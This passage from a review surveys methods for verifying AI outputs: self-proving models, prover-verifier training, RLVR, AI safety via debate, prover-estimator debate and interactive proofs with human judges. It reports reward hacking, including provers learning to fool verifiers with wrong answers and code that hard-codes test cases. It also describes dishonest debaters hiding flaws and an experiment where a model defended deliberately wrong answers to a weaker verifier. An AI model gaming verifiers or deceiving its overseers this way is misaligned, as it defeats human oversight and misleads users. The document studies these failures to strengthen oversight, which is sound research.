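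Amit and colleagues point out that the legibility experiment and their own self-proving models use the same relaxed form of completeness, in which the prover only has to succeed on most inputs. The two methods differ in soundness, because Kirchner and colleagues could only show that their verifier resisted the attacks they tried. They also needed problems with known answers to train it.

### Verifiers with no special training

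Developers can also skip the training and have one off-the-shelf model question another. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) uses this method to decide which answers to trust. The prover gives an answer and supports it with three to five separate claims. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim, for up to twelve turns. The method classes an answer as trusted if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

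The method was tested on graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond and on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions.

| Benchmark | Prover / verifier | Share trusted | Correct among trusted | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
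| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

On GPQA Diamond, the verifier's decision was informative. On Humanity's Last Exam, with the same two models, the answers it accepted were wrong more often than the others. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. With a stronger pair of models, the verifier's decision was informative again. A user would therefore have to test a verifier on the kind of question she plans to ask, using examples with known answers.

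A simpler method did better on GPQA Diamond. Sonnet answered each question eight times, and the system accepted an answer only if all eight attempts agreed. It accepted answers to 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were correct. This took eight model calls per question, while the prover and verifier took about three. But the two methods make different mistakes, and answers that passed both tests were correct 96.3% of the time.

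None of these figures guarantees soundness. Sedoc and colleagues assume that the prover honestly defends its best answer, and say that a strategic prover could defeat the method.

### From RLVF to RLVR

Rewarding a model with a simple automatic check also does without a proof of soundness, and is now much more common than using a trained verifier. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, November 2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the last stage of training for a family of open language models. The model receives a reward only if its output passes a check, such as matching the known answer to a maths problem or following a precise formatting instruction. In the largest model, this stage raised the score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 59.9% to 67.3%, and the average across all benchmarks by about one point. Other researchers have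 since applied RLVR to medical reasoning, computer vision and robotics.

Amit and colleagues had published RLVF six months earlier. They describe RLVR as an implementation of RLVF with KL regularisation, a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Lambert and colleagues call RLVR "a novel method" in their abstract, and do not mention RLVF or self-proving models in the abstract or introduction.

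Neither RLVF nor RLVR seems to have originated the basic training loop. Kirchner and colleagues cite a March 2024 paper in which Havrilla and colleagues had already used reinforcement learning to reward a language model for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues published another example in July 2024, a model trained only for correctness. Amit and colleagues themselves class RLVF as outcome supervision, a term they take from a 2022 paper by Uesato and colleagues. The more distinctive part of RLVF is its verifier, which can question the model over several rounds, comes with a proof of soundness, and can still check answers after training.

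RLVR often lacks such a verifier. A developer can compare answers with an answer key during training, but a user with a new maths problem has no key. Matching the final answer also doesn't check the reasoning that led to it, which is how Kirchner and colleagues got correct solutions that people struggled to follow.

### When the model exploits the verifier

In his 2026 lecture, Paradise remarks that the verifiers used in this kind of training "have rarely been provably sound". This matters because reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong outputs. For example, if a coding model earns a reward for passing five tests, it may learn to write a program that recognises those five inputs and returns the expected outputs.

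Kirchner and colleagues measured this effect with their trained verifiers. In one set of experiments, they rewarded the prover only for its score from the verifier, whether or not its answer was correct. The prover eventually learned to earn high scores with wrong answers, and its accuracy fell below 20%. They added these answers to the next verifier's training data and repeated the process. The prover then generally took longer to find a new weakness, and it found none in some of the larger verifiers during the full 8,000 steps. But people didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions.

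Paradise is now studying RLVF with average-case soundness, a weaker requirement that would limit a verifier's error rate on average instead of in every case. He says in his lecture that the notion may be useful or may lead to "verifier hacking". An average-case guarantee would be much easier to obtain, since developers could estimate the error rate from examples.

Training can raise a verifier's error rate by changing which answers the model produces. Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of a model's wrong answers before training, because it always accepts a few particular mistakes. Reinforcement learning can steer the model towards those mistakes until the verifier accepts nearly all of its wrong answers. If the verifier instead has a worst-case soundness error of 1%, it accepts each wrong answer with probability at most 1%, so training cannot push the acceptance rate for wrong answers above 1%.

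## Human judges: debate and the response from AI safety researchers

Many questions call for human judgement, so there is no answer key to train a verifier on, and the material may be too long or complicated for a person to judge alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed helping the human judge with a second AI model that argues against the first one's answer. Nobody has to write a specification, because the judge decides what counts as correct.

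### How debate works

Two models receive the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum. Developers have the models debate each other many times and train them on the verdicts.

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If both debaters always choose their best argument, the judge can decide from this one exchange, without seeing a full list of points for and against each place.

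"AI safety via debate" describes an experiment in which the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels. The debaters saw the whole image, argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge was 88.9% accurate with six pixels revealed by the debaters and 59.4% accurate with six random pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 48.2%. Unlike debaters who argue in English, however, these debaters couldn't lie about the evidence they showed the judge.

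Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting. They also expect debates to take place mainly during training. The trained model can then answer without a debate, so a user doesn't get the proof of each answer that a self-proving model would give her.

### What a second debater adds

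To see which questions a debate could settle in principle, replace the judge with a fast program *H* that accepts or rejects Alice's claim about a question *q*. If Alice sends a single message *x* and nobody replies, she can win when

∃*x*: *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1,

which means that some message convinces the judge. If Bob may reply with *y*, she needs a message that survives every reply:

∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

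Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". With polynomially many turns, these formulas express exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Researchers write this result as DEBATE = PSPACE. Interactive proofs with one prover can also check these problems.

Counting primes illustrates Bob's role. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and her two counts must add up to 26. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, and Alice splits it again. After at most seven rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. A range of a billion numbers takes about 30 rounds.

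Without Bob, the judge wouldn't know which half to examine. If Alice hid one lie in each split and the judge picked halves at random, she would have a 2⁻³⁰ chance, or about one in a billion, of picking the half with the lie every time.

The proof that IP = PSPACE removes the need for Bob by turning the problem into algebra. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). These expressions can also be evaluated at other numbers, such as *x* = 3 and *y* = 5. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a prover who gives a false polynomial is wrong almost everywhere. The verifier can therefore catch the lie by checking a random point, without being told where to look.

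### Why human judgement breaks the one-prover proof

Suppose one step of the problem is a lawyer deciding whether a clause is enforceable. A computer stores the clause as zeros and ones, and the lawyer can read it as ordinary text. The algebraic proof would require her to judge a "clause" in which some of the zeros and ones have become 3s and 5s, which she can't do.

Theorists represent the lawyer as an oracle, a source of answers that every party can query but not inspect. A theorem relativises if it remains true when every party has access to the same oracle. DEBATE = PSPACE relativises because the debaters still take turns and the judge queries the oracle only about ordinary text. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites work from 1994 showing that it becomes false with access to some oracles.

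The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded from this that, as a rule of thumb, an interactive-proof result has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Chen and colleagues quote this rule. The team considers the condition necessary but not sufficient, because a single shared oracle represents the limits of human intuition but not the limits of the models' intuition.

AISI's rule applies where something like a person does the checking. The team accepts that other techniques can work with a stronger verifier, citing the paper by Amit and colleagues as an example. The verifier in that paper is a program whose code everyone can read, so the algebra remains usable. On this view, self-proving models suit problems such as circuit design but don't solve the problem for which Irving and colleagues proposed debate.

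### Using fewer human judgements

The original theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power, which no real model has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed "doubly-efficient" debates, in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even if its opponent has unlimited time. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task.

In the simplest version, one model writes out its whole argument, the other disputes one step, and the judge examines only that step. She doesn't need to read the rest because she can question separate copies of each model, which can't coordinate their answers. A contract with 10,000 clauses then requires no more human judgements than one with 100.

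People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover uncertain judgements. In their example, a model reviews research on caffeine and learning and has to exclude studies with clear flaws. It predicts that 75% of people would call a particular study flawed. If the other model disputes this, human raters judge the study, and the first model wins if their answers are close enough to its prediction.

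The number of judgements is proportional to *K*², where *K* measures how strongly small changes in individual judgements can affect the final result. Even *K* = 1 would require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step with the constants in the published protocol. A version that needs fewer may be possible, but a constant number of judgements may still be too many to be practical. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) gives a more general theoretical result, which is that any problem debate can decide needs only on the order of log *n* steps, where *n* is the length of the question.

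Unlike in the original proposal, the models still debate when somebody uses them after training, but without a human judge. The user trusts the first model's answer unless the second objects. This gives her a check on each answer, as a self-proving model would, but it misses any mistake that the second model can't find or doesn't try to find.

The method also requires an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. A very capable model might reach correct conclusions without being able to produce such an argument.

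### Arguments with flaws that nobody can find

Writing out a complete argument takes a lot of work, which recursive debates, like the one about primes, avoid by examining one part at a time. But a dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so difficult that its opponent can't find the false one. Beth Barnes described this weakness in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. It also appeared in experiments where no one had designed the debates to produce it.

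For example, suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can quickly find out that it isn't prime with a standard test. Alice divides the possible smaller factors into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without finding the factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for numbers of this size. If the rules require him to name the false claim, he will probably lose.

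*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to locate the flaw. He gives each of Alice's claims a probability of being true. Alice then picks a probability she considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the example, Bob can give each claim a 99.9% probability, which is consistent with one in 1,000 being false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't show that any of his estimates is wrong.

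The new rules also reject some correct arguments. If the number really were prime, Bob could give the same probabilities, and Alice could only reply that each 99.9% should be 100%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument unstable if its conclusion depends on differences this small, and their protocol rejects such arguments. Alice would have to find a stable argument, perhaps a different kind of proof that the number is prime.

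They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win. They also prove that an honest estimator using a comparable amount of computing wins on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and corrected the error and are now co-authors. The current version dates from July 2026.

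### Doing without the second debater

Chen and colleagues objected in July 2026 that debate needs two models with equal abilities and the right incentives, at least one of which tells the truth. Developers can get equal abilities by using two copies of the same model, but the copies may share blind spots.

Experiments give some reason to keep the second model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Both human and AI judges were less accurate with a consultant that argued for the wrong answer half the time than in debate. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured relevant evidence. But the judges in these studies had no sound procedure for catching a dishonest consultant, and Chen and colleagues set out to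 design one.

No such procedure can work for every task. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that interactive proofs can't relativise for all computations. Roughly, if a computation's result depends on every answer from an unpredictable oracle, the verifier has to check all of them and saves no work. Chen and colleagues therefore look for kinds of tasks to which this limit doesn't apply.

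Their first workaround applies to robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. The verifier can then check a random sample. If 1% of the judgements in the prover's record are false, the chance that 300 random checks miss them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5%. If fewer than 1% are false, the result is still correct, provided the computation is robust to errors at that rate.

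The full protocol needs more than spot checks:

1. The prover carries out the task and records every question for the human oracle, with its answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so it can't change the record later.
2. It proves that the record matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks random entries. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the human oracle.

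Without the fingerprint, the prover could wait to see which entries the verifier picked and give true answers only for those. Without the second step, the record might have nothing to do with the result. This version is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also describe a version that is sound against any prover, but it takes more rounds, and more human judgements when later questions depend on earlier answers.

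The legal contract in Chen and colleagues' example isn't robust, because changing one judgement can reverse the verdict that every passage is correct. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. That would reduce random human error, but it wouldn't make the contract robust enough for spot checks to save work. With 1,000 passages and three judgements on each, changing two of the 3,000 judgements could still reverse the verdict, so the protocol above would need more than 3,000 spot checks, over three times the number of passages. In a debate, the opponent only has to point out one bad passage, if it can find it. Spot checks seem better suited to results that depend on many judgements, with no single one decisive.

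Their second workaround doesn't require robustness, but it assumes that the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. The verifier can again catch a lie, this time with a single query at a random point. Human judgement doesn't have this structure, but a standard method can turn a database into such a polynomial. But the value at a random point generally depends on every entry in the database, so the verifier needs a trusted source that can compute it.

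Amit and colleagues train self-proving models to produce proofs for computations that already have interactive proofs. Chen and colleagues describe a different aim, which is to extend such proofs to computations that use an oracle. Training a model to act as the prover in one of the new protocols could combine the two approaches. The protocols are purely theoretical for now. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust and whether the protocols can run efficiently in practice.

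AISI has helped fund this alternative to debate through its Alignment Project, whose support Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The fund had reached £27 million when AISI announced its first 60 grants, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which presents a new debate protocol, cites both Chen and colleagues and the original paper on self-proving models.

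### Judges who make mistakes

The analyses of doubly-efficient debate and of single-prover proofs treat human judgements as the definition of a correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if the judge is wrong about some questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, addresses a version of this problem. In its setting, a person questions one model about a claim whose truth doesn't depend on her judgement, and she sometimes carries out a check incorrectly.

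Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when she makes no mistake, and let *c* be the lowest probability that she carries out the check correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

If *q* is 50% and *c* is 90%, this is 55%. A false claim then has at most about a 5% chance of passing five checks, however the model adapts its answers. But the person's mistakes can also make a true claim fail. If every mistake led to a rejection, a true claim would pass all five checks only 59% of the time.

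Several small checks can still be better than one large one. In an example with assumed error rates, a person can verify the product of two matrices by multiplying them again, or spend the same effort on five simpler random tests. If she multiplies again, she has at most a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong product and at least a 93.8% chance of accepting a correct one. With the five tests, these bounds are 3.3% and 91.1%.

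Random checks are much less useful when there may be only one flaw, as with the contract. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and the organiser checks them one at a time at random, with 90% reliability. The schedule would have to pass more than 300 checks, enough to go through the whole list three times, to keep her chance of accepting it with a single flaw below 5%.

The guarantee depends on knowing *q* and *c*. No people took part in the paper's experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the verifier. Haiku accepted 12 of them. When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep its defence convincing, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could be due to chance. Haiku followed no prescribed set of checks, so these results measure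 its resistance to two strategies and don't establish a limit on what a more deceptive model could achieve.

### Paradise's planned work with several provers

Paradise also plans to work with more than one prover. The last slide of his March 2026 lecture lists a "(Multiprover) proof system for AI Scientist", a joint project with Yoshua Bengio, Shafi Goldwasser, Oliver Richardson and Avishay Tal. The slide gives no further details, such as whether the provers would compete, as in debate, or answer separately so that a verifier could compare their answers.

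The name may refer to a system that Bengio and Richardson are developing at LawZero, a research organisation. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe it as an AI that would seek to understand the world without preferring any particular outcome. They hope to make it safe by limiting its goals and its ability to act, but not its intelligence. Paradise doesn't say on the slide whether the proof system is for this AI.
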